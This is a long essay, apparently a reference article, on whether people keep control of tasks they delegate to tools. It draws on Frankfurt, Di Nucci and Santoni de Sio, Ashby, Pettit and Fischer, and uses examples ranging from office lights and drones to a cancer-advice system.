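# Control through delegation: can you keep control of what you hand to a tool?

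## Having control and exercising it

Control through delegation is the idea that a person can keep control of a task after handing it to someone or something else, such as an employee, a machine or a habit of her own. The subject belongs partly to the philosophy of action, which asks how what people do differs from what merely happens to them, and partly to the philosophy of technology. People adopt new devices largely to control a task better, and then worry that they have lost control of it to the devices. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) gave this pattern its name. Whether the worry is sound depends on what control is, and above all on whether someone who does nothing to steer a process can still have control of it.

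### The coasting driver

The best-known example comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who published it in *The Problem of Action* in 1978. A car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he may reach the bottom without touching the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, a form of control that he can have without ever intervening. Frankfurt set two conditions for guidance, which Di Nucci (2013) adopts in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*: the driver must be prepared to intervene if needed, and he must be in a position to make a difference, "more or less effectively", when he does.

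Both conditions are necessary for control. A driver who has fallen asleep may have perfect brakes, but he is not prepared to use them. A driver who is awake but hasn't noticed that his brakes and steering have failed is prepared to intervene but can't. Their cars may move exactly as the car in Frankfurt's example does and stop at the same spot. Frankfurt's driver differs from them in that he would have braked if a dog had run into the road.

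Frankfurt was arguing against a theory of action that Donald Davidson had made standard. On Davidson's view, a movement counts as an intentional action only if the right desire and belief caused it, as when someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it. Davidson himself described a problem case. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci attributes the problem to the climber's lack of control, and he takes this as a reason to examine, as Frankfurt did, the agent's relation to the movement while it is happening. For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when some mechanism is ready to correct it if something pushes it off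 course. That mechanism need not be the person, since the pupil of an eye widens and narrows to suit the light without its owner doing anything. A person acts when she herself is ready to make the corrections.

The definition of action gives another reason to accept a kind of control that involves no activity. Suppose that an action is a movement under the agent's control, and that control is something the agent does. Then controlling is itself an action that needs controlling, and the account is circular. Di Nucci concludes that control must fundamentally be something one can have while doing nothing, and he calls guidance a passive form of control. This argument applies only if action is defined through control, a premise that a follower of Davidson can reject. The example of the coasting driver doesn't depend on that premise, since most people who hear it agree that the driver has control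 of the car, whatever their theory of action.

The example differs from delegation in one respect. Gravity moves the car, but nobody has given gravity a task, and it makes no corrections. A good assistant or a thermostat does. When someone delegates a task, the delegate does most of the compensating that Frankfurt described, and the open question is whether the delegator is still ready to step in.

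### Controlling without having control

Ordinary English uses "control" for both an activity and a capacity. Controlling something, or exercising control over it, means steering, monitoring or correcting it as it happens. Having control means being able to settle how something goes, whether or not one uses that ability, so the coasting driver has control even when not exercising it.

Someone can also exercise control without having it. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) describe a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that thieves robbed it from underneath. They suggest that she was controlling all night but had no real control. They admit that this intuition is open to dispute. A doubter could reasonably answer that the guard was controlling the entrance, and had control of it, but was never controlling the vault.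 On that account, exercising control and having it coincide in this case.

Their other example is harder to explain away. A man who cannot play tennis watches the incoming ball and concentrates on the movement of his arm, yet he still cannot control the shot, even though it has his full attention. A person can therefore do all the watching and adjusting they are able to do and still lack the capacity for control. This holds even if, as someone might insist, the man is only *trying* to control the shot, since "controlling" can be a word for success, like "winning". Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio conclude that control is a capacity, "definitely not an activity and possibly not even a state".

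### Powers that nobody uses

Other powers, like control, can be had without being exercised. Anthony Kenny, in *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), distinguished a power from its exercise and from its vehicle, the physical ingredient or structure that gives something the power. Whisky in a sealed bottle has the power to intoxicate. That power is exercised when somebody gets drunk, and its vehicle is the alcohol. David Hume had denied any real distinction between a power and its exercise. Political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, Robert Dahl among them, came close to the same position when they looked for power only in recorded cases of one party prevailing over another. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), called this mistake the exercise fallacy, and he called the parallel mistake of identifying a power with its physical basis the vehicle fallacy.

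Both mistakes are easy to make about machines. Someone who infers that the coasting driver lacks control because he is doing nothing has equated the power with its exercise. Inferring that a supervisor has control because there is a red button on her desk equates the power with its vehicle, and the button may not be connected to anything. Morriss cared about unexercised powers for a practical reason. People want to know what others could do to them and, when something goes wrong, what somebody could have done to prevent it. They can't learn either from a record of what happened.

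According to *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, agents have power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. So someone who can help bring about an outcome but cannot prevent it does not have power over it in this sense. Aristotle's example of a two-way power was medicine, which a doctor can use to heal a patient or to harm him. The coasting driver has such a power, since he can let the car run or stop it, while the man with the failed brakes can only let it run.

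Political philosophy has the most developed account of how a power can matter even if its holder never uses it. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defends a conception of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic. On this view, a person is dominated in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interference means removing one of the options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person can therefore be dominated without any interference. In a conversation published by Persuasion, Pettit recalled the Romans' example of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave may do much as he pleases all his life, but only with his master's permission, so he is not free. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say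 what she likes at election time. He writes that the employer's will is still "ultimately in charge".

The master is in much the same position as the driver. The master is content with how the slave behaves, just as the driver is content with the car's course, and neither intervenes, though both could. The stakes differ because a slave, unlike a car, has a claim against being in anyone's power, but having a power without using it works the same way in both cases.

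Critics of Pettit's theory have argued that it is absurd to count unused powers against other people's freedom. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who spent the 1990s keeping a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. The general never fired one, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus found it very hard to believe that his own freedom increased when the general surrendered the missiles. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that conclusion. It argues that the general had actual, exercisable power over everyone within range, and that such cases are useful because they expose gaps in the institutions that ought to protect people. Whichever side is right about freedom, the example does not undermine the distinction between having a power and using it. Gaus himself described the general as having the capacity to interfere, but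 objected to counting such a capacity, unused and unknown, against other people's liberty.

### The simple conditional and where it fails

If control is a capacity, there ought to be some way of saying when a person has it, and the obvious proposal uses an "if". Let S be a person and X the thing in question:

*S has control over X if, were S to try to change X, X would change as S intends.*

The proposal comes from G. E. Moore, who suggested in *Ethics* (1912) that "he could have done otherwise" may mean that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. It deals correctly with most of the cases so far. The coasting driver would stop the car if he tried, but the man with the failed brakes would not. The master would succeed if he tried to make the slave obey, while the tennis novice who tried to send the ball down the line would hit it into the net.

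The sleeping driver is a problem for the simple conditional, however. If he tried to stop the car, it would stop, because he would have to be awake to try. So by that conditional he has control of the car while asleep. The conditional captures the part of Frankfurt's account about being in a position to intervene but omits the part about being prepared to.

A deeper difficulty is that some capacities vanish when someone calls on them. Philosophers call these "finkish", after a device that C. B. Martin invented in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). In one version of his example, a device attached to a live wire cuts the current the instant anything touches the wire. Before anyone touches it, the wire is live, even though the conditional "if someone touched it, current would flow into her" is false.

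Something similar can happen to a shopkeeper who turns off her burglar alarm every morning by typing a six-digit code. She has done it so often that she no longer thinks about the digits. (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio give typing a PIN without thinking as an example of control handed over to habit.) One day the siren goes off by mistake while she is serving a customer. With the noise in her ears and people staring in from the street, she tries to remember the code and cannot. She really was able to turn off the alarm on all the quiet mornings, but she lost that ability because of the same siren that made her need it.

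On the simple conditional, she had control over the alarm the day before. To decide whether something would happen if she tried, one normally imagines the situation most like the actual one in which she does try. The day before was quiet, and an attempt made in the quiet would have succeeded. But the only attempt she had any use for was the one under the siren, which was bound to fail. The conditional leaves out what would prompt her to try. A defender might say that she never lost the code, since it came back to her at lunchtime, and that stress only blocked it, as packing material keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Philosophers call such a disposition masked. The difference between finkish and masked dispositions is useful for the study of dispositions in general, and Di Nucci mentions both when he suggests that one might explain guidance as a bundle of dispositions.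 The difference matters less for control, because the siren keeps sounding in either case.

The conditional therefore needs additions, one of which is knowledge. Suppose the bank guard could have stopped the thieves with a single telephone call. She would have succeeded had she tried, but she did not try because she had no sign that there was anything to stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes knowledge in its account of control, which it defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. It holds that this takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail while the other two work perfectly, for instance because the signals are distorted or arrive late.

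A person must also know that she has the power. Pettit says of domination that someone who doesn't know she has the means to interfere in another's choices is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere, and has only a "material power". The same is true of a passenger who could stop a runaway tram by pulling a lever but doesn't know what the lever does.

Control also requires enough time to act. A driver who needs forty metres to stop has control over whether he hits something sixty metres ahead, but not something ten metres ahead, even though his brakes are the same. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time, along with lack of force, among the ways control fails. How much time is enough varies enormously with the task. Someone who leaves a pot to simmer has minutes to notice a mistake, while the driver may have a second.

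What the shopkeeper lacked was a capacity that survives its own trigger. Adding this to knowledge and time gives a longer formula:

*S has control over X if, were X to start going otherwise than S wants, S would learn of it in time, and an attempt by S to change it, made then and in the conditions that the trouble brings with it, would succeed.*

The "were" clause is now about trouble arising rather than about an attempt. This is closer to Frankfurt, who wrote that behaviour is purposive because certain causes would affect it if its course were in jeopardy. The new formula still allows S to notice the trouble and not intervene, as a person with control surely may. It can also be met to different degrees, which fits Frankfurt's phrase "more or less effectively". It is much harder to satisfy than the simple version, and anyone who wants to say that people keep control of what they delegate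 has to decide how much of it to accept. Some philosophers would reject its starting point and say that control need not involve an ability to intervene.

### Delegation and its motives

Delegation means handing a task, or control of a task, to another person, a machine or a habit. When a manager asks her assistant to book flights, she is the delegator and he is the delegate. Chin and colleagues would call her the "entity", which sets the goal, and him part of the "system", which she uses to reach it. She may hand over any or all of the sensing, deciding and intervening, and what she hands over affects what she can still do. She hands over less to an assistant who books the flights she chooses from a list than to one who picks the flights himself and reports only if something goes wrong.

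A tool is an artefact that a person uses for her own purposes. Many tools do no controlling: with a handsaw, the carpenter makes every correction to the cut. A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler, so the householder no longer has to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who described how, when tools take over control on a large scale, a person stops operating a process and starts supervising the machine that operates it.

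People delegate for two quite different reasons. Strategic delegation is delegating because the delegate does the task better. An amateur photographer leaves the focusing to her camera because the camera focuses faster and more sharply than she can. Economic delegation is delegating because it saves time, attention or money, even if the task is done no better. A man with a robot mower may get a lawn no neater than the one he used to mow himself, and he gets his Saturday back. (Economists use "strategic delegation" for something else, the practice of owners who instruct their managers to depart from profit-seeking in order to influence rival firms.)

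Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio recognise both motives and give priority to competence. They write that if the system that runs an office's lights were no better at it than the people who work there, it would not be obvious why anyone should hand the job over, though they add in a note that commercial pressure may be part of the answer. The economic literature tends to give more weight to saving effort. Classical delegation theory, as *Agentic Loafing* summarises it, weighs the time and effort that delegating saves the principal (the delegator) against the risk that the agent will use its discretion for its own purposes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) likewise credits agency theory with the observation that delegation saves the principal's attention.

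Most real cases mix the two motives, but each limits control in a different way. If the photographer delegates because the camera is better, she will often make the picture worse by overriding it, so her ability to step in gives her less useful control than it seems to. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, describes this trade-off in digital replicas of real people that run on language models. She argues that their users get more control over the outcome only by giving up control over the process that leads to it. The man with the mower, by contrast, could do the job well himself, but checking on the machine uses up part of the Saturday he was trying to free.

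If a person hands a task to a delegate and stops controlling it, does she still have the capacity to determine how it goes, at the moments when she would need it and for as long as the arrangement lasts? The answer may depend on the level of the task being considered because, as Chin and colleagues point out, someone can lose control of a detail but keep control of the larger goal it serves.

Philosophers and social scientists have given four main answers to whether a person keeps control of what she hands to a tool. The first is that she does, because she has outsourced only the activity of controlling. The second is that control depends on whether the tool's behaviour responds to human reasons, not on whether she is ready to intervene. The third is that some of the control passes to the tool along with the work. The fourth is that she may keep the full capacity for control but still loses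 something, because exercising control is valuable in itself.

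## The case that delegation keeps control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio give the most direct defence of the view that a person keeps control of what she delegates. In a 2014 chapter for a book about robots in film, they argue that nobody has reason, in principle, to fear a machine merely because no person is directly and consciously controlling it. Anyone who thinks a particular machine is dangerous therefore has the harder task of saying where delegation to it should stop.

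### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the premise that control is a capacity, which a person can have without exercising it, as the coasting driver does. According to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, the delegator hands over the activity of controlling, which means monitoring and correcting. So she can give up that activity and still keep the capacity.

It follows that delegation need not reduce her control and may increase it, because the delegate may be better at the activity than she was. The authors see no need to choose between the weaker claim and the stronger one, since either would answer someone who objects that technology takes control away.

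The premises establish only that someone can delegate an activity and keep control. A woman who hires a chauffeur and a woman who sells her car both stop driving, but only the first still decides where the car goes. The authors therefore require the delegator to keep overall control of the system to which she has outsourced the activity. If she does, they regard delegation as a form of empowerment. They use a modest example to work out what overall control requires.

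### The office lights

The lights in Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's office corridor come on automatically when somebody walks through the door. Members of the department used to flip a switch, which people sometimes forget or can't be bothered to do. Now nobody controls the lights from moment to moment, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the members may even have gained control. The automatic system guards against laziness and forgetfulness, and so gives them more control over how much energy they use.

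Members gain control over the practice as a whole, so the strong claim is plausible for the electricity bill. It is less plausible for a single lamp at a given moment. A member may well have less control over that lamp than before, since she can no longer leave it on for a colleague who is due back in ten minutes.

On their account, overall control of the lights depends on a decision procedure that is reversible and open to the people concerned. Suppose the department voted for automatic lighting at a meeting. The members have control because they could call another meeting and vote to remove it. If the university's administrators chose the system and the staff had no influence on the choice, the staff have no control over the lights, even if they like them.

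Someone might think control requires more than this, such as a switch that returns the system to manual. The paper's reply is an example in which a visitor objects to the corridor's lighting system because she knows of one that uses even less energy. The members could hardly tell her that they had no control over the lighting because the wall had no switch. They would have to admit to some control and offer to raise her objection at the next meeting.

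The visitor's complaint does show that the members are answerable for the lights, but being answerable for something is not the same as controlling it, as the authors point out when they discuss weapons. They also concede in a footnote that the intuition rests partly on the lights suiting everyone who uses them. The lights would not suit a member who works late and sits so still that they switch off every twenty minutes. She has some control over whether the department keeps them, but the next meeting is three weeks away and she can't control whether she has light at her desk tonight.

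### Why drones need a button

The paper sets a stricter condition for control of autonomous military drones. In its example, a political leader has access to the procedure by which her government handed military tasks to the drones. If the drones have no shut-down button, she may be responsible for what they do, but she no longer controls them. A person may be responsible for events beyond her control if she had some control over earlier things that could reasonably have been expected to lead to them.

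Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio give no rule for telling the cases apart. They suggest that the criteria for control may vary with the social and technological setting, so some form of contextualism about control may be true. A simpler explanation is that one standard covers both cases. If control requires that an attempt to change things would succeed in time, a monthly meeting is fast enough for lights, which can do very little harm in a month. A cabinet decision next month is too late for drones, which can kill people this afternoon. Only something like a button is fast enough for them, and it works only if somebody is watching, can recognise the mistake before the strike, and has a signal that reaches the aircraft.

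On this explanation, a slow procedure is enough to control the office lights because mistakes there do little harm and take effect slowly. Many of the cases that worry people about automation lack these conditions, so the lights are a less useful precedent than they first appear.

Di Nucci sounded more confident two years later in *Are drones out of control?*, a guest post for the website GAEI. He wrote that delegating control normally strengthens it, whether the delegate is a person or a system, and that there is no principled reason to think drones limit anyone's control. The American drones he had in mind had remote pilots, so the post need not conflict with the chapter. He objected to them on political grounds. The Obama administration reported that strikes between 2009 and 2015 killed between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians, though other estimates of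 civilian deaths ran as high as 800. Di Nucci thought many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had a weapon that made such killings politically acceptable. If he is right, delegation can increase the delegator's control and still be bad for everyone else.

### Habit, skill and the body

The chapter's case for delegating to machines relies on an analogy with habit. A tennis player who has practised enough no longer looks at her racket. She has handed the details to processes that run without conscious attention, and she can do so because she has become good at the task. The authors sum this up as "more control, then, results in less controlling". They even say there is something wrong with *not* delegating in such cases, and a player who still has to think about her grip does have less attention for her opponent.

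Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described two kinds of walking in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). After early childhood, people walk along pavements without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind does mind his steps. He thinks about what he is doing, tests his footing and stays ready for emergencies. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio treat the mountaineer as an exception that shows how control normally works. They hold that a person's mastery of walking is ordinarily all the control she needs, and that she performs no extra act of controlling.

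Ryle drew the contrast to separate habit from skill, so it fits their purpose a little awkwardly. He thought that habits merely repeat themselves, whereas a skilled performer adjusts each performance in light of the last, so the mountaineer is the one whose walking shows judgement. Besides, the pavement walker is safe partly because she can start walking as the mountaineer does, minding her steps, when she sees ice ahead. She can take over from her habit, at least while she keeps in practice, but a machine may or may not leave its owner able to take over from it.

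An obvious objection is that a body differs from a machine someone has bought. A drone can short-circuit and fly off on its own, while a leg can't, and people know their own bodies and minds in a way they will never know a piece of equipment. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between a person's own systems and external ones. They cite Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. They add that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably than machines, since nobody designed them.

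Freudian slips show how limited self-knowledge is, and so do experiments on priming, in which exposure to certain words alters people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best-known experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly, but other researchers have since failed to reproduce that result. The authors knew of the controversy. They made this part of their argument conditional on the research being sound and added that little depended on it.

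Anyone who has made a slip of the tongue knows that self-knowledge has gaps. But the reply deals with knowledge better than it deals with intervention. A walker who stumbles can usually catch herself, because the same nervous system detects the stumble and moves her legs. The leader depends on a radio link to her drones and on other people's willingness to act on what she says. The parallel could also support the opposite conclusion, because if people are as ignorant of their own workings as they are of a drone's, they may have less control over themselves than they suppose, and no more over the drone. Defenders of the parallel would reply that slips and primed behaviour remain at least indirectly within a person's control, which is probably true in most cases.

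### Evidence that delegation increases control

The best experimental evidence for the strong claim comes from research on people who delegate to their own future surroundings. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X" an "implementation intention". An ordinary intention sets only a goal, such as finishing a report, whereas an implementation intention settles in advance when, where and how to act, so that the situation prompts the action. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explicitly describe this as delegation, in which the planner hands control over starting the action to a specified situation by forming a strong mental link between that situation and the response.

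*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a meta-analysis that Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran published in 2006, pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who made if-then plans achieved their goals more often than people who had only the goal, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of the people without a plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2009) report a study that objectively recorded how people took their medication over a month. The rate of taking it on schedule was 79 per cent with if-then plans and 55 per cent without.

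In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published a much larger meta-analysis. Silicon Canals reports that it covered 642 independent tests, with effects ranging from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66 across cognitive, emotional and behavioural outcomes. The 2006 average is near the top of that range. At the bottom, the average planner does better than only about 61 per cent of non-planners. The evidence is generally stronger where people already care about the goal. A vague plan helps less, because someone who resolves to work on a proposal "sometime tomorrow" must still decide when to begin.

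These studies count goals achieved, which is not quite the same as measuring control, but their results still bear closely on it. People usually fail to act on a good intention because they forget it or are busy with something else when the moment comes. An if-then plan helps at that moment, so the planner's ability to do what she intends holds up better under those conditions. The shopkeeper's memory for her alarm code did not hold up in this way. The studies therefore support the strong claim for starting an action and for a delegate inside the delegator's own head. Extending the result to machines requires the analogy with habit.

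Di Nucci's example of an external delegate is his bicycle lock. While he works, it secures his bicycle in the courtyard better than he could by standing there himself. He keeps the key, and he has more control over where the bicycle will be at five o'clock than he would without the lock.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, offered a theoretical reason why a limited controller can achieve more through a delegate. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a series of moves. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and the two together fix the outcome. Suppose that the same response never produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. Each outcome can then absorb at most one disturbance for every response available. If D is the number of possible disturbances and R the number of responses, the number of different outcomes, O, has a lower limit:

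*O ≥ D / R*

Even a perfect regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below four. It would need twelve responses to hold the outcome constant. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It at first appears to rule out the strong claim, because a person with three responses seems to have only three to pass on.

Ashby's way round this was to regulate in two stages: a person builds or selects a machine, and the machine handles the disturbances. Selecting the machine takes far fewer decisions than doing its work. Picking the right thermostat from sixteen is equivalent to making four yes-or-no decisions, and the thermostat then switches the boiler correctly thousands of times a winter. The law still applies to the machine, which needs as many responses as its disturbances demand, but the person doesn't have to supply them. In Ashby's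 terms, a person can supplement a regulator's capacity from elsewhere but can't simply magnify it. He had already argued in 1952 that a chess-playing machine could outplay its designer.

Ashby's argument shows how a person can bring about regulation that she could never carry out herself, but not that she controls the machine once it is running. If she changes her mind about the temperature and the thermostat has no dial, its effectiveness at holding the old temperature works against her. Her four decisions also have to be right, so she must be able to recognise a good thermostat. Overall control remains a separate condition, as it is in the chapter.

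### Two limits and a sleepwalker

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think direct conscious control is preferable to delegation when either of two risks is present. The first is that the scripts guiding a person's less than fully conscious behaviour conflict with her general goals. A harmless example is a woman who means to drive to the station on a Saturday but ends up outside her office. The second is that an outsider takes over the behaviour while the person isn't attending to it, and turns it against her. For example, an accounts clerk who saves herself thought by paying every invoice on arrival is easy to defraud with a convincing false invoice. They cautiously extend both limits to military robots.

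To show how badly things can go without direct conscious control, they cite the case of Kenneth Parks. One night in May 1987, Parks, a 23-year-old in Ontario, drove more than twenty kilometres to his in-laws' home, killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

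If Parks was asleep, his skills still worked well enough to steer a car through several towns' worth of streets, but they served no goal of his. The case is an extreme example of a script that conflicts with a person's goals. It is a poor example of delegation, though, because Parks had not handed anything over and could not take control back while he slept. Many drivers get home safely while thinking about dinner, and they also pay hardly any conscious attention to the road, but a child stepping off the kerb would bring their attention back at once. So a defender of delegation can accept the case fairly easily, since Parks lacked the overall control that the argument required from the beginning.

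The risk of capture is a harder problem for the defence. In the defence, this risk is a reason for caution, to be weighed against the benefits of delegating. But if an outsider could take over a delegate whenever he liked, the delegator's control already seems to depend on the outsider leaving the delegate alone, even if he always does. Pettit would describe a delegator in that position as dominated. On this view, a drone with a known security flaw is partly out of its owner's control before anyone exploits the flaw.

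### The control paradox and a cancer adviser

In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci extended this work to technology and politics at large. In the DataEthics interview *Bioethics Professor*, he gave killer robots and self-driving cars as examples of the paradox. Each is supposed to improve control of a task but could undermine that control.

If the weak claim is correct, much of the fear of losing control to machines comes from confusing the activity of control with the capacity for it. But Di Nucci doesn't dismiss all of the fear as confusion. In the interview he accepted that the more doctors use machine learning, the more authority they give to the data, and he thought medicine could cope with doctors losing that authority. He would not accept an opaque algorithm, though. He said people must be able to reconstruct and explain every step, or they lose "meaningful human control". He also said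 they may delegate some control but never responsibility.

That condition is much stricter than the one for the corridor lights, whose users needed access to a meeting but no knowledge of sensors. Taken literally, it would exclude most machine learning systems, since even their developers can rarely explain a particular output step by step. The condition is easier to accept if it applies only to machines that make decisions, and Di Nucci does distinguish between asking a machine for advice and letting it decide.

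His example was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system read a patient's records and gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments, marked green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for advised against. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, use it to show that a hospital can have strategic reasons for delegating without economic ones, or the reverse. They point out that the system's advice was close to a decision. A tool that gives a complete list of treatments can end up making the choice if a busy doctor lets it.

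IBM appealed to both motives in marketing Watson. The strategic reason to use it was that it detected patterns humans might have missed, IBM claimed, and the economic reason was that it agreed with physicians in the vast majority of cases, leaving them free to concentrate on care. The early studies measured only agreement. In India, Watson's suggestions included the experts' chosen treatment in 96.4 per cent of lung cancer cases and 81.0 per cent of colon cancer cases. In Thailand the overall figure was 83 per cent, with a low of 76 per cent for breast cancer. Both studies counted it as agreement if the experts' choice appeared on the amber list. IBM had funded the Indian study, and some of its employees co-wrote the Thai one.

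No rate of agreement with the doctors could have shown that Watson was better than they were. If it had agreed with them every time, it would have been as good as they were. Where it disagreed, we can't tell from the figures who was right. Agreement could support economic delegation at most, and Di Nucci and colleagues argue that saving money is the wrong kind of reason for giving a machine the decision itself, because what matters about a cancer treatment is whether it is the best one for the patient. A hospital that confuses saving money with improving treatment may think it has a better case for delegating than it does.

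The same distinction limits the strong claim, that delegation increases control. A delegate that is better at the task can increase the delegator's control over it, while one that only saves her time may let her control something else. If the delegate saves time but does slightly worse work, even the weak claim, that she keeps control, depends on whether she would notice the mistakes.

### One vote among many

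The defence depends throughout on overall control, which for the office lights means having a say in a department meeting. A critic can question how much control that gives each member. Suppose that a department of fifteen decides by majority, and that each of the other fourteen members is equally likely to vote either way. One member's vote settles the matter only if the others split seven to seven, which happens about 21 per cent of the time. Among a million and one voters, under the same generous assumption, a single vote is decisive about once in 1,250 elections. If control means being able to settle an outcome, most people who share a procedure with many others have very little control.

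A defender can first argue that the control belongs to the group. The chapter describes what "we" decided and could reverse, and the department as a whole surely can have its lights removed. But it doesn't follow that each member has this control. The department's power to turn on the light is little help to a member sitting in the dark who can't do so herself.

A better reply is that access to a procedure gives a member more than a vote. She can put the lights on the agenda, argue and persuade, and in a department of fifteen a person with a good case often wins. Pettit holds a similar view of the state. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 145* quotes a passage in which he writes that it matters less that government always follows the people's will than that they can contest what it does. But being able to contest a decision doesn't mean being able to settle it, so a defender who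 takes this line has to allow that control comes in degrees and that a citizen has a low degree of it. The column also complains that people increasingly depend on platforms and technical devices that none of them really controls. A procedure answers that complaint only if the person making it has access to the procedure.

*The Control Paradox* discusses the same difficulty in politics. Voters delegate power to representatives in order to be governed better, and many then feel powerless and neglected. According to the publisher's description, Di Nucci suggests that this lack of direct control may help to explain populism, and that a better understanding of delegation could be part of the remedy. That understanding would help voters who underestimate how much control they have, but not those who already judge it correctly.

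The defender's best reply is that people may already have been sharing control before they delegated anything. The weak claim is only that delegation need not *reduce* control, and a citizen never had more than a small share of control over her country's wars. If her government hands some of the fighting to machines and leaves the procedure as it was, her share may be no smaller than before. Even the corridor switch was one that any passing colleague could flip back. This reply works where people already shared control, but not where one person had it to herself. Suppose a tenant used to set her own bedroom radiator, and her building now has an automatic system governed by a vote of 201 households. If each of the other 200 votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, her vote will decide the temperature about one time in eighteen.

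## The case that control means answering to human reasons

The tenant whose vote decides the temperature about one time in eighteen may still have a warm room whenever she has good reason to want one. On one influential view, the heating is under human control if it responds dependably to such reasons, even if nobody is operating it or ready to step in. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the first full account of that view.

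Santoni de Sio had defended delegation four years earlier in his chapter with Di Nucci. The chapter used a corridor's automatic lights to explain overall control but gave no general test for it. The 2018 paper proposes one, starting from weapons that select and attack targets without further human help. Campaigners had demanded that such weapons remain under "meaningful human control", and many governments adopted the phrase before anyone had worked out what it meant. One fear was that a machine might kill civilians and no court could fairly hold anyone responsible.

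Putting a person "in the loop" doesn't remove that fear. An operator who only presses a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but she has too little information and too few options to affect much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to define control as something other than being present, and they found a basis for this in a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

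### The learner and the instructor

A driver normally has two kinds of control at once. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) imagines turning his car to the right. He signals, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner, and so has what he calls guidance control. He could also have turned left, and this power to make the car go differently is regulative control.

A driver can guide a car without being able to make it go anywhere else. Suppose he steers to the right, and the steering has a hidden fault that would have sent the car the same way even if he had tried to turn elsewhere. He doesn't try, so the fault never shows, and he guides the car just as he would have guided a sound one. Fischer sums up his position as driver: "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car".

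In a note, Fischer replaces the fault with a person. The car now belongs to a driving school and has dual controls. The learner steers right, but if she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor could have made the car go right anyway. She has guidance control without regulative control. Fischer describes only the learner's control, but the instructor's is easy to infer. He isn't guiding the car, since he touches nothing. But if his pedals and wheel work, he can force a right turn or permit a left one, which looks like regulative control. The two then have different kinds of control during the same turn, since she is controlling the car while he has control of it.

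Frankfurt and Fischer use "guidance" differently. Frankfurt's coasting driver guided his car while doing nothing, because he was ready and able to intervene. Fischer's guidance control involves actually steering, and a person can have it without any power to change course. The learner has guidance control but lacks guidance in Frankfurt's sense, because her attempt to turn left would fail.

Fischer separates the two kinds of control to argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. He imagines a man called Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the sea, quickly decides to help and dives in. Had Matthew considered walking on, an irresistible feeling of guilt would have driven him into the water. He couldn't have done otherwise, but he still deserves praise. Such examples have never won general agreement, and Fischer (2012) allows in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* that most philosophers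 who think about them may be unconvinced. Some critics argue that the person always keeps some small alternative, or else that the example assumes what it is meant to prove.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this dispute by borrowing the theory "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". It describes control without mentioning intervention, and that description may be a good one even if Fischer is wrong about praise and blame. But they also want their account to ensure that someone is responsible for what machines do. If responsibility requires alternatives, a machine could meet all their conditions without anyone being responsible for what it does.

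### Reasons and ownership

Unlike a passenger in a runaway car, the learner steers by ordinary deliberation, a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own.

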